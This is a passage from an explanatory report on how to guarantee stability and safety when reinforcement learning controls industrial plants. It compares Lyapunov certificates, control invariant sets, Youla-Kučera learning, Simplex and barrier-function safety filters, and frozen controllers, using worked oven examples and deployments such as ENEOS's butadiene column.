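The last term, a single unit of a common type of neural network, makes the controller cut the power harder when the oven is more than 6 °C too hot. Without disturbances, the next error is 0.4x for x up to 6, and 12 − 1.6x above that. The next error is therefore smaller in magnitude than the present one, and V = x² falls, for every error except zero in the certified region between −20 and 20 °C.

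When the error is 25 °C, the next error is −28 °C, so V rises. The error then shrinks to −11.2 °C, so the oven still recovers. A failed check therefore shows only that this V cannot prove the loop stable, not that the loop is unstable.

Now suppose further training changes the 4 to a 6. For errors x above 6 °C, the next error becomes 18 − 2.6x, and the certified region shrinks to errors below 11.25 °C. An oven that starts 15 °C too hot is 21 °C too cold at the next step, but a test that starts 10 °C too hot would not reveal the problem. Changing one weight has made the old certificate false, and in general every policy update requires a new check.

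A larger network has too many straight pieces to solve by hand. A verifier instead divides the region into boxes, calculates limits on the network's output in each box, and splits any box whose limits are too loose to decide. If it finds a state where V rises, that state can go back into the training data. The number of boxes grows rapidly with the number of state variables, a problem Berkenkamp and colleagues also had with their grid. The verifier works on a model of the plant, so the certificate covers the real plant only if the check allows for the model's error.

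An engineer could let such a policy keep learning from production data, but could deploy each new set of weights only after it passed the verifier. The controller would therefore stay fixed between checks while product is in the oven.

### Restricting the choice of commands

A stability guarantee can still hold as the controller learns if it does not depend on the controller's weights. *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto, 2000) achieves this by restricting the learner to commands that lower a Lyapunov function.

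If an oven is 4 °C too hot and b is anywhere between 0.2 and 0.5, the next error without disturbances is 3.6 + b·u. A rule that the error must shrink by at least a quarter, to between −3 and 3 °C, lets the learner cut the power by any amount from 3 to 13.2 kW. It can explore freely in that range, and even if its weights are terrible, the error still shrinks by at least a quarter every minute. With disturbances of up to 3 °C, the ultimate bound is 3/(1 − 0.75) = 12 °C, compared with 10 °C for a fixed gain of 1. The freedom to explore therefore raises the worst-case bound by 2 °C, which the learner has to make up for with better control in ordinary operation.

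Perkins and colleagues proved a more general theorem for plants that have to reach a target region. Let L be a function bounded above and below on the states outside the target, and suppose the plant can leave those states only by entering the target. If, at every step, L has at least a fixed positive chance of falling by at least a fixed positive amount, the plant reaches the target with probability one. Because L is bounded, a long enough run of such falls must end in the target. Such a run has at least a fixed positive chance of occurring in every block of that many steps, so the chance that the plant never reaches the target is zero.

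This allows three designs with different amounts of freedom. Suppose L starts at 15 and a trusted rule lowers it by 1 a minute until the plant reaches the target, where L is 0. In the last two designs, the trusted rule takes over at random in one minute out of five.

| What the learner may do | Time to target with the worst possible learner |
|---|---|
| Only commands that lower L by at least 1 | At most 15 minutes |
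| Any command that does not raise L | 75 minutes on average |
| Any command | More than 70,000 years on average |

The last figure assumes that the learner undoes all progress whenever it acts, so the trusted rule has to act fifteen times in a row. No sensible learner is that bad, but a guarantee "with probability one" is of little use to a plant without a time limit.

The experiment used a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly, so it had to swing back and forth to gain energy. L was the negative of the pendulum's mechanical energy. Over 20 runs of 100,000 trials each, the two restricted designs performed far better than the unrestricted one early in learning, when mistakes were most likely. However, the restrictions limited what the learner could eventually achieve. At the end, with exploration switched off, the unrestricted design performed best, reaching the target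 about 6% faster than the trusted rule alone.

Perkins and Barto (2003) later let the learner switch among complete controllers that an engineer had designed with Lyapunov methods so that switching in any order is safe. Switching is safe if the same Lyapunov function V decreases under every controller.

These guarantees hold after a weight update without a new check, provided L is correct. Perkins and colleagues acknowledge that finding a correct L can require complete differential equations for the plant. Their theorem also covers reaching a target once, but most process controllers have to keep the plant at the target, and only the first two designs extend easily to that task.

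### Control invariant sets in a reactor

A control invariant set is useful for keeping a plant within limits because, from any state in the set, some available command keeps the plant in the set. An ordinary invariant set is defined for one particular controller. In the fouled oven, the band of errors from −8 to 8 °C is not invariant under K = 1, but under K = 2 an error of 8 °C can become at most 0.5 × 8 + 3 = 7 °C, so the band is control invariant.

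Bo and colleagues calculated the largest such set for their reactor and used it throughout offline training. Every episode started inside the set, and the agent was rewarded for keeping the reactor's state there rather than merely within the physical limits. Whenever the state left the set, the simulator returned the reactor to its previous state so the agent could try again.

| Training episodes | Failures, physical limits only | Failures, with the set |
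|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 34.30% | 8.42% |
| 30,000 | 19.83% | 6.55% |
| 50,000 | 14.58% | 4.84% |

The set makes training much more efficient, but a policy that fails in one episode out of twelve is not safe. Results also ranged from 0.02% to 13.90% across 20 training runs that differed only by chance. Bo and colleagues therefore do not rely on the offline policy.

In the online stage, a model predicts the next state before any command reaches the reactor. If the predicted state is outside the set, the agent trains on this failure and proposes another command. After a fixed number of attempts, the controller takes a safe command from a backup table. This resembles a safety filter, except that rejected commands also train the policy. The reactor stayed in the set in all 10,000 simulated episodes. On its own, the agent failed in 7.91% of test episodes before the online stage and 0.02% afterwards.

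When there are disturbances, the method uses a smaller set and searches for the worst disturbance before it approves a command. The reactor again never left the set in 10,000 episodes. When Bo and colleagues removed the worst-case search, the reactor left the set in 28 episodes.

Their theorem guarantees that a plant that starts in the set stays there forever, provided that the model and the disturbance limits are right and the agent can retrain as many times as it needs before each command. The last condition is unrealistic. With the worst-case search, one round of retraining took about two seconds on a desktop computer, and the reactor needs a new command every six seconds, which leaves time for two rounds. In practice, the guarantee therefore depends on the backup table, which must contain a safe command for every state where the agent might fail.

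The check applies to each command and not to the weights, so it remains valid after any update of the policy, but not after a change in the reactor. If deposits build up in the cooling jacket, for example, the old set may include states that are no longer safe, and an engineer has to calculate a new one.

### Searching only among stabilising controllers

The remaining method changes what the algorithm learns. *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System* (2021) traces it to the late 1970s, when control theorists found a way to describe every controller that stabilises a given linear plant. The description, called the Youla-Kučera parameterisation, has one free part, Q, which can be any stable system. (It has nothing to do with the Q-values of RL.) For a plant P that is stable by itself, the controller is

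K = Q/(1 − Q·P)

Lawrence and colleagues let the RL algorithm learn Q. In operation, the controller runs a simulated copy of the plant and sends it the same commands as the real plant. Q computes the next command using only the difference between the measured and simulated outputs (plus the setpoint, if it changes).

If the copy is exact, the commands affect both outputs equally and cancel out of the difference, leaving only the effect of the disturbances. The learned part's commands therefore do not affect its input, so there is no feedback loop through it that could become unstable. Bounded disturbances give a bounded difference, a stable Q turns that into bounded commands, and a stable plant turns those into a bounded output. This argument does not require Q to stay constant over time.

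In the clean oven, the difference d obeys

d(k+1) = 0.9·d(k) + w(k)

where w is the disturbance, at most 3 °C a minute. A simple Q works out the latest disturbance from two successive differences, w(k−1) = d(k) − 0.9·d(k−1), and responds with u(k) = −q·w(k−1), where q is the number to be learned. The temperature error then obeys

x(k+1) = 0.9·x(k) − 0.5·q·w(k−1) + w(k)

and its ultimate bound is 3·(1 + 10·|0.9 − 0.5q|).

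| q | Ultimate bound, °C |
|---|---|
| 0 (no control) | 30 |
| 1 | 15 |
| 1.8 | 3 |
| 5 | 51 |

The best value of q, 1.8, cancels each disturbance one minute after it occurs. A value of 5 performs very badly but keeps the oven stable, whereas an ordinary feedback gain of 5 would make the same oven unstable. The learner can even change q every minute to any value between 0 and 5, and the bound is still 51 °C. The method therefore gives the learner a lot of freedom, but stability alone does not protect the product, which scorches at 8 °C above target.

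### How much model error Q can tolerate

No copy is exact. Suppose the oven has fouled to b = 0.2 while the copy still has b = 0.5. Each kilowatt now heats the oven by 0.3 °C less than the copy predicts, and the controller mistakes the shortfall for a disturbance:

u(k) = −q·[w(k−1) − 0.3·u(k−1)]

The learned part now responds to its own previous command. The commands stay bounded if 0.3·q is below 1, so q has to stay below about 3.3. This is an example of the small-gain condition:

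(largest amplification by Q) × (largest amplification by the model error) < 1

The condition also applies when Q changes over time, as long as the largest amplification accounts for every change. With q = 1.8 the product is 0.54, so a controller that learned on the clean oven remains stable as the oven fouls.

The reverse case, in which the copy describes the fouled oven, is dangerous. The best q is then 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. Cleaning the oven brings the product to 1.35, and the commands grow by 35% a minute. A weight update can skip a new stability check only if the algorithm also keeps Q below a fixed size, and to set that size, somebody has to supply a trustworthy limit on the model error. Learning within error bounds requires much the same information.

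### Building the copy from data

Lawrence and colleagues build the copy from recorded data instead of equations. For a linear plant, every possible short history of commands and measurements is a weighted sum of recorded histories, if the recorded commands varied enough. To make a prediction, the controller finds the weights that reproduce the latest history and applies them to the measurements that followed the recorded ones. When the data are noisy and the record is short, the copy may be unstable even though the plant is stable. Lawrence and colleagues prove that this problem disappears in the limit as the record gets longer, but an engineer can't work out from that result how much data is enough.

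Their theory covers stable linear plants with one input and one output. The main test simulated a laboratory rig in which a pump has to hold the water level in a draining tank. The existing PID controllers kept running, and the learned part only added corrections. Over 20 training sessions of 100 episodes each, the reward improved consistently and levelled off after about 40 episodes. The theorem applies only approximately to this test because water does not drain from a tank linearly. One of the co-authors works at Honeywell Process Solutions, which may explain why the test resembles an ordinary process loop.

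Lawrence and colleagues also returned to the two-gain controller that ordinary RL had repeatedly destabilised. This time, a calculation replaced each proposed pair of gains with the nearest stabilising pair, and training never entered the unstable region. As hardware evidence, they cite earlier work by Friedrich and Buss, who combined RL with a Youla-Kučera controller and a crude model on a real two-joint robot.

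There is a catch if Q has internal memory and learns at every step. Lawrence and colleagues write the matrix that updates a linear Q's memory as

A = L⁻¹·M·L

where M shrinks every vector and L is an invertible matrix. Every such A is stable. But if L changes along with M, the controller is switching between stable systems that have different Lyapunov functions, and the sequence as a whole may be unstable. One remedy is to keep L fixed and make every M shrink vectors by at least a set proportion. The length of L·z, where z is the memory, then falls under every update when there is no input, and one Lyapunov function covers them all. Another is to update Q only between runs.

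For nonlinear plants, *Youla-REN* (Wang and Manchester, 2021) uses a type of neural network for which every choice of weights gives a closed loop where the effect of the starting state decays exponentially. The paper also covers uncertain plants and tests the approach in simulation. *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers as a linear feedback* (2026) notes that such methods typically require a stable plant, or a controller that already stabilises it from every starting state, which engineers rarely have. They more often have a linear controller that works near the operating point. The paper adds a learnable nonlinear part to such a controller, but the stability guarantee then holds only for starting states close enough to the operating point.

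## The case for a separate safety layer around the learner

Building a proof into the learner means restricting what it can learn. Engineers who take the fifth position leave the learner unrestricted and put a simpler program between it and the plant. That program checks each command and replaces any that could lead to an unsafe state, so only the program and its fallback need a proof. The learner can change at every step because the proof doesn't depend on its weights. Bo and colleagues' reactor controller already worked this way in its online stage.

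*Stable adaptive control with online learning*, an early paper on the idea, proposed monitoring the controllers that a learning algorithm suggests and rejecting those that lead to instability. It proves that a linear system then stays stable under any online learning method. The supervisor that Rosa and colleagues tested on Rohrs' plant is similar, but it can detect a bad controller only after running it for a while. The Simplex architecture, control barrier functions and predictive safety filters check each command before it reaches the plant.

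### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle behind Simplex with two sorting programs, a slow one that has been verified and a fast one that is too complex to verify. The fast program runs first, under a time limit, and may only rearrange the list. A quick check then shows whether the result is in order. If the result is late or out of order, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

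It is often impossible to tell whether a command to a plant is the right one, so Simplex instead accepts any command that leaves the plant in a state the simple controller can still handle. Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws based on those of the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

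Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, call the set of states from which the fallback controller can keep the plant safe its recoverable region. At each step:

1. The learning controller proposes a command.
2. A decision module predicts where that command could take the plant by the next step.
3. If every possible next state is in the recoverable region, the command goes to the plant.
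4. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over.

Let the fallback for the clean oven be K = 1, with the limit at 8 °C above target. From any error x up to 8 °C, this fallback keeps the oven within the limit, so all these states are recoverable. The decision module therefore accepts a command u if

0.9·x + 0.5·u + 3 ≤ 8

When the oven is 4 °C too hot, any command up to 2.8 kW passes. If the learner proposes 5 kW, the fallback takes over and sends −4 kW.

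The fallback can be slow or wasteful. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback doesn't need to do everything the advanced controller does, as long as it can maintain or recover safety. According to Sha, engineers still have to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs on time, and that it works correctly.

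According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running. Bak (2009) applied the architecture in industry because formally verifying all control software is often impractical (*Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*).

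In the traditional version, the fallback keeps control permanently after taking over, so a plant would lose its learner at the first mistake. Phan and colleagues added a way for the learner to regain control. While the fallback runs the plant, software simulates what each of the learner's commands would have done and uses the results to retrain the learner. The learner takes over again once a simulation shows that it would not trigger another switch for a set number of steps. Safety doesn't depend on when the learner returns, because the decision module still checks every command.

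### Control barrier functions

Simplex either accepts a command or discards it. A control barrier function allows a smaller correction. It is a function h that measures the remaining safety margin and is zero at the limit. The rule is

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(now)

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the margin that one step may use. If every step obeys the rule, h after k steps is at least (1 − γ)^k times its starting value, so it never becomes negative. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives essentially this proof.

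Suppose a simpler oven has a limit of 200 °C, and each kilowatt above the level that holds the temperature adds 0.5 °C a minute. At 190 °C, the margin is 10 °C. With γ = 0.8, a one-minute step may use 8 °C of that margin, so the largest allowed command is 8/0.5 = 16 kW above the holding level. If the learner proposes 10 kW above that level, the filter passes the command unchanged. If it proposes 30 kW, the filter cuts the command to 16 kW.

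Now suppose the true gain is 0.75. The same 16 kW heats the oven by 12 °C, to 202 °C. With γ = 0.2, the filter allows only 4 kW, and the oven reaches 193 °C. If the learner always proposes too much heat, the margin after one step is

h·(1 − γ·true gain/modelled gain)

The oven therefore stays within its limit as long as γ times the ratio of the gains is at most 1.

| | 80% rule | 20% rule |
|---|---|---|
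| Largest command at 190 °C | 16 kW | 4 kW |
| Next temperature if the gain is 0.5 | 198 °C | 192 °C |
| Next temperature if the gain is 0.75 | 202 °C | 193 °C |
| Largest true gain the rule tolerates | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| Time to come within 1 °C of the limit, if the model is right | 2 minutes | 11 minutes |

The 20% rule also works better when there is a delay. If the heat arrives a minute late, the 80% rule allows 16 kW twice before the thermometer reading changes, and the oven reaches 206 °C. Under the 20% rule, the oven stays below 200 °C.

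Disturbances need their own allowance. If they can add 3 °C a minute, the rule becomes

0.5·u + 3 ≤ γ·h

At the limit, h is zero and the heater has to cut 6 kW. If it can't, h is not a valid barrier function, because the definition in *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) and similar works requires every safe state to have an available command that satisfies the rule. In general, the filter has to find the permitted command closest to the learner's proposal. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) notes that this problem is usually nonconvex for controllers that work in discrete steps, which can make it hard to solve in the time available.

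### The predictive safety filter

Checking only the next temperature can fail if the plant is slow to respond. Suppose the heater can change its output by at most 4 kW a minute, and the simple oven is at 194 °C with 8 kW of extra heat. The 80% rule allows 9.6 kW, which takes the oven to 198.8 °C. The heater cannot go below 5.6 kW in the following minute, so the oven reaches 201.6 °C. A valid barrier function would have to include the heater's output as well as the temperature.

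The predictive safety filter, which Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, proposed for RL, looks further ahead. At each step:

1. The learner proposes a command.
2. An optimiser searches for a plan of N commands that stays within all limits and ends in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. The first command should be as close as possible to the learner's.
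3. If a plan exists, the filter sends its first command and stores the rest.
4. If the search fails, the filter falls back on what remains of the last valid plan.
5. Once that plan is complete, the plant is in the terminal set and the known controller takes over.

If the learner proposes 12 kW at 194 °C, the oven reaches 200 °C in one minute and 204 °C in two, even if the heater turns down as fast as it can. The filter therefore reduces the command to 8 kW, the most for which a safe plan exists:

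| Minute | Extra heat, kW | Temperature at the end, °C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 198 |
| 2 | 4 | 200 |
| 3 | 0 | 200 |

If the next search fails, the filter still has the commands for minutes 2 and 3, which bring the oven to 200 °C and hold it there. The safety proof repeats this argument at every step. The filter either finds a new safe plan or continues the old one, so with a perfect model the plant never breaks a limit, whatever the learner proposes.

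A plan that ends exactly at the limit leaves no room for error. For a model learned from data, Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the limits along the plan, much as MPC does with learned error bounds, and guarantee safety only with a chosen probability. In a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), they warn that even minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail. They add a recovery mode that may temporarily break the limits, so it always has a solution, and prove that it steers the plant back towards states where a plan within the limits exists.

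### A filter on a 23-tonne wheel loader

The best field evidence comes from outside manufacturing. In *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader*, Roullier, Chevet and colleagues (2026) put a predictive filter on a 23.2-tonne loader that moves materials such as soil and gravel. One RL policy proposes speed and steering commands, and another makes the machine follow the speed command. Both learned offline in a simulator built from the loader's recordings, and neither adapted on site. The filter checks the proposed commands four times a second, and every plan must end in a state from which the loader can stop before reaching an obstacle.

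The filter uses a simpler model than the simulator. To allow for its errors, Roullier and colleagues ran recorded commands through this model and measured how far its predictions were from the machine's actual positions. They used the largest error as a safety margin around every obstacle. Their safety proof holds only while the model's error stays within that margin, and recordings alone cannot guarantee that it will.

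The site test used a reference path only 0.75 m from the corridor walls. The loader is about 3 m wide, so following the path exactly would have driven it into a wall. The filter kept the loader's sides at least about 0.5 m from the walls and then brought it back to the path. Commands arrived every 0.28 seconds on average, slightly slower than the planned 0.25, with one delay of 0.59 seconds near the end. This is good evidence that a predictive filter can run in real time on heavy equipment. But a loader can be made safe by stopping it, which is not always true of a hot chemical reactor.

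In simulation, Roullier and colleagues compared three versions of the filter on a long path with several obstacles. The first version considers only the learner's next command. It made the loader jerk back and forth in front of the first obstacle, and the loader never got past it. The second version stays close to the learner's whole sequence of commands, and it finished in 177 seconds with a mean tracking error of 3.6 m. The third version, which they put on the machine, also penalises distance from the learner's intended path. It finished in 137 seconds with a mean error of 1.5 m.

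None of the three hit an obstacle, but the first was useless. Wabersich and Zeilinger acknowledge that a safety filter keeps the system safe but doesn't necessarily control it well. In the simple oven, a learner that always proposes 30 kW drives the temperature up to the limit and holds it there, even if the target is 190 °C. This breaks no limit, but all the product may be bad. Roullier and colleagues leave a proof of convergence to future work.

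### Tests on simulated process plants

In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that needs no plant model in operation. It solves the same kind of optimisation problem as a predictive filter, but RL chooses the problem's parameters. The reward penalises broken limits and unnecessary changes to the proposed command. They tested the filter in simulation on the quadruple tank, a standard laboratory process in which two pumps feed four connected tanks.

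The commands came either from a standard linear controller with added errors or from a crude rule that ran the pumps at full command for 50 steps and then switched them off. Each test had 100 episodes of 100 steps. The last two columns show the total squared change each filter made to the commands.

| Source of the commands | Steps outside the limits without a filter | Change by model-based filter | Change by learned filter |
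|---|---|---|---|
| Linear controller, mean error 0.2 | 2.35% | Almost 0 | 0.03 |
| Linear controller, mean error 1 | 41.02% | 3.96 | 15.47 |
| Linear controller, mean error 5 | 49.14% | 9.26 | 25.27 |
| Crude on-off rule | 93.63% | 62.01 | 60.73 |

Both filters prevented every violation. The model-based filter mostly intervened less, so the learned filter's main advantage on the tank is that it needs about 120 times less computation per step.

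The learned filter did better at balancing a pole on a moving cart. The model-based filter used a linear approximation of the nonlinear plant for this task. In one test, the system was outside its limits in 68% of steps with the model-based filter, 23% with no filter, and 0% with the learned filter. Yin and colleagues attribute the model-based filter's poor result to its short planning horizon, but the inaccurate model may also have contributed.

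Yin and colleagues also give a mathematical test that could certify the learned filter. It searches all safe states and all possible proposals for the combination that takes the plant furthest towards or beyond the edge of the safe set. If the plant stays inside the set even then, the filter is safe. But the search needs a linear model of the plant, which the training did not need, and it is hard to solve exactly. They do not report a completed certificate for the tank, so the evidence for the filter's safety there is experimental.

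In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) from Imperial College London and Shell studied a simulated polymerisation reactor. They trained their policies on records from 100 differently tuned PI controllers in each of three scenarios. One policy copied the recorded actions, and a stronger one learned which of them had worked best. The "grade changes" in the table are switches from one polymer product to another.

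A second neural network predicts how far the reactor will be from its setpoints after a given action. For any state of the reactor, this predicted error is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the action. Before each action, the controller adjusts the policy's proposal by a small step in the direction that reduces the predicted error. Scores run from 0 for the worst recorded run to 100 for the best.

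| Scenario | Copying policy | With correction | Stronger policy | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 41.2 | 66.2 | 98.6 | 96.7 |
| Grade change down | 72.6 | 80.8 | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| Grade change up | 4.7 | 66.9 | 88.4 | 88.9 |
| Mean | 39.5 | 71.3 | 92.0 | 92.3 |

The correction greatly improves a weak policy and barely changes a strong one, although it raised the stronger policy's worst start-up score from 72.7 to 81.1. It reduces setpoint error but doesn't check any limits, even though Durkin and colleagues call it a safety layer. Reducing setpoint error can conflict with staying within limits. The corrected copying policy reached its setpoint faster but overshot more at first, and the team had to tune the step size because large steps could cause instability. In this reactor, one setpoint is 355 K and a runaway reaction starts at about 365 K.

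### What filtering does to learning

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter need not limit how good a learner can become, although engineers have often assumed that it does. The paper treats the filter as part of the plant, so the learner faces an ordinary RL problem and the usual convergence results apply. An ideal filter passes every safe command unchanged, so the best safe policy is still available. No other policy can outperform it, because only safe commands reach the plant.

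The proof requires that the plant and the rewards do not change over time, that training starts in a safe state, and that the same filter stays in place after training. The filter must also be ideal, intervening only when a command would take the plant out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. In the simple oven at 190 °C, an ideal filter allows 20 kW, while the 20% rule allows only 4 kW. The theorem does not cover the 20% rule, because the rule is stricter than an ideal filter in order to protect the oven from a wrong model.

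Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car, with five training runs per method. One filter used simulation to check whether the car could still reach a safe stop, and no run with it broke a limit. The other relied on a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than either of the two unfiltered methods. With both filters, the car's final performance matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods.

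A learner can also come to depend on the filter. In the simple oven under the 80% rule, the filter reduces proposals of 17, 30 and 100 kW to 16 kW. All three earn the same reward, so the learner has no reason to prefer 17 kW. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* that such corrections give the learner little information about how to avoid the next one.

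Phan and colleagues measured the effect on an inverted pendulum by training policies with two RL algorithms for a million steps each and testing them from 1,000 starting states. Policies trained on the fallback's replacement commands proposed an unrecoverable command in every test run, while those trained on the rejected commands, with a large penalty, never did. The plant is safe in both cases while the filter works, but only the policies trained on rejected commands would have been safe without it.

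Cao and colleagues' remedy is to blend the two commands before the danger becomes acute:

u = (1 − λ)·u_learner + λ·u_safe

λ rises from 0 to 1 as the risk increases. Lin and colleagues' batch controller also blended an old rule with a learner, but it reduced the old rule's weight on a fixed schedule. Here the safe controller regains influence whenever the plant approaches a limit, and the learner's random exploration shrinks at the same time. Cao and colleagues tried the method on a physical cart-pole as well as in simulation. Their formula for λ relies on an approximation and accepts a small probability of an unsafe command, so a plant would still need a hard check behind it.

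### When the plant changes

The safety layer also depends on a model, which can become outdated while the learner keeps adapting. Suppose fouling lowers b from 0.5 to 0.2 in the first oven, but the Simplex decision module still uses 0.5. At 7 °C above target, the module accepts a cut of 2.6 kW because it calculates that the error will be at most 8 °C, which is the oven's limit, but the real error can reach 8.8 °C.

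Switching to the fallback doesn't solve the problem, because on the fouled oven K = 1 doesn't guarantee the limit from any starting point, so the recoverable region is empty. Engineers could update the safety layer's model from live data, but the layer would then be a learning system too and would need its own proof.

The alternative is to design the layer for the whole range of b. With K = 2 as the fallback, the band from −8 to 8 °C is invariant for every b from 0.2 to 0.5. The decision module then has to check each command against the worst-case b. When the oven is 6 °C too hot, for example, the learner has to cut at least 2 kW, compared with 0.8 kW if b were known to be 0.5. That seems a modest restriction for a guarantee that still holds after fouling. If a fault takes b outside this range, the guarantee no longer holds, and the plant has to rely on its interlocks.

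## The case for freezing the controller during production

A plant with a learner, a safety filter and a fallback controller has three programs to maintain. Engineers who take the sixth position prefer the simplicity of a frozen controller, which changes only when they release a new, tested version.

When K is constant, the proof with V = x² applies to the oven again, and no update can move the gain towards instability. If the controller is a neural network, a verifier needs to check each version only once.

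Bad data also do less damage when the controller is frozen. If the oven's sensor gives one false reading, a controller with a fixed K sends one wrong command and then corrects the resulting error. An adaptive controller may also change its settings in response, and its commands can then stay wrong after the sensor recovers.

The main advantage of freezing a controller is that its earlier test results still apply. Every batch without a violation increases N in the 3/N limit on the violation rate, while each update to a learning controller resets N to zero. After an incident, engineers can also reproduce each command by feeding the recorded measurements to the same version of the controller. For an adaptive controller, they would also need the full history of its settings.

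### The ENEOS butadiene column

The best evidence comes from a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. ENEOS and Yokogawa, the automation company that supplied the controller, reported the results. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports a talk by Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference, and Yokogawa sponsored the coverage.

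The column separates butadiene from hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. Its liquid level has to stay steady because fluctuations can spoil the product, and the column should use as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Rain or snow can upset both by suddenly changing the air temperature. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the plant's staff had tried to automate the two valves involved with both the ordinary control system and advanced process control, which uses a predictive model to set targets for PID loops. Neither worked well enough, so operators adjusted the valves by hand about every 15 minutes. Sakura said ENEOS chose this task because it did not want to replace conventional controllers that already worked.

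The learning algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), is a form of RL that Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed in 2018. Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of its inventors, said in Hydrocarbon Processing's *AI's use in chemical plant operations* (2022) that it needs only about 30 learning trials. The project began in August 2020 and went through four stages:

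1. Engineers built a simulator of the column from design information and plant data, and FKDPP learned on the simulator.
2. They checked the resulting controller against past operating records, including what it would have done when problems occurred. If its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training.
3. For six months, the AI only made suggestions. Operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the control system.
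4. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI moved the valves itself, for 35 days without a break.

Sakura reported that nobody had to take over manually during those 840 hours and that all the product met its specification. At their usual pace, operators would have adjusted the valves about 3,360 times in that period. Some operators were nervous at first because the AI moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. One plant staff member recalled several phone calls asking whether it was all right to stop the AI.

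They could have stopped the AI at any time and returned to conventional operation. According to Sakura, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Rule-based limits also restricted it, and the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active. Yokogawa (2022) adds that the companies had planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned.

The plant then shut down for scheduled maintenance, and a revised model went into operation in April 2022. Yokogawa (2023) announced the model's formal adoption after almost a year of testing, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C between summer and winter and the composition of the feedstock changed from day to day. In 2026, Sakura reported that the AI had been in use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, without problems caused by the model.

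ENEOS and Yokogawa also report that steam use and the related CO₂ emissions fell by about 40%. The figure applies only to the steam used to maintain the column's liquid level, not to the whole plant. The saving is impressive for one column, but the baseline was manual control, so it doesn't show whether a controller that kept learning would have saved more.

The safety record is also limited. If the 35 days count as independent trials, they show only that a manual takeover is necessary on fewer than about 9% of days. Four years without a takeover would lower that limit to about 0.2%, but only if the same version ran throughout. The April 2022 revision restarted the count, and plant staff later worked on a further model.

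### Do the column's parameters change in operation?

Yokogawa's accounts describe a frozen controller, although they do not state outright that the parameters are locked. The controller was trained on a simulator. When the model needed improvement, Yokogawa's engineers revised it using an analysis of plant data from ENEOS, and the plant started the new version after the shutdown. Plant staff said of the next model that "if it doesn't work, we can go right back to our current model".

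*Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, describes training FKDPP before installation. Software builds a simulator from two years of plant records, the algorithm learns on that simulator, and engineers then install the finished model at the site. The paper also reports that the ENEOS model resumed work after a shutdown without retraining. Its marketing comparison of FKDPP to an engineer who is "constantly learning, adjusting" suggests that the controller keeps learning during production, but "adjusting" may mean only that the commands respond to new measurements, as they do in any PID controller.

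Yokogawa's accounts of the shutdown are also inconsistent. In 2023 Yokogawa announced that the same model could remain in use even after modifications to the plant, but its later account describes a new version in April 2022. Both can be true if the old model would still have worked and the new one was an improvement, or if the announcement refers to a different shutdown. Only the 2023 announcement is evidence that a frozen controller can cope with a modified plant.

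### Other deployments

The controllers that companies reported deploying in 2025 and 2026 also appear to be frozen. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several AI agents control a unit that uses an amine solution to remove acidic gases. According to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025), Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, evaluated them and then introduced them in three phases. In initial results, the unit used 10–15% less amine and steam, and about 5% less power. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports that the plant's safety and interlock functions remained fully intact. Because Yokogawa trained and evaluated the agents before introducing them, learning probably ended before installation, although neither article's account proves it.

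Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical producer, gives its AI less authority. Its COMPAS system, which Evonik described in November 2026, helps operators in Marl and Antwerp separate 1-butene from similar molecules. The developers simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained models on the results. The models recommend an efficient operating point within seconds, but the operator makes the final decision. Evonik reports that the first applications use about 6% less steam per unit of product.

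Yokogawa sells a product that separates learning from operation in the same way. According to Yokogawa's *AI Control Learning Service*, customers create a control model in a cloud tool, where it learns on a simulator. They then install it on an edge controller, a small industrial computer near the equipment.

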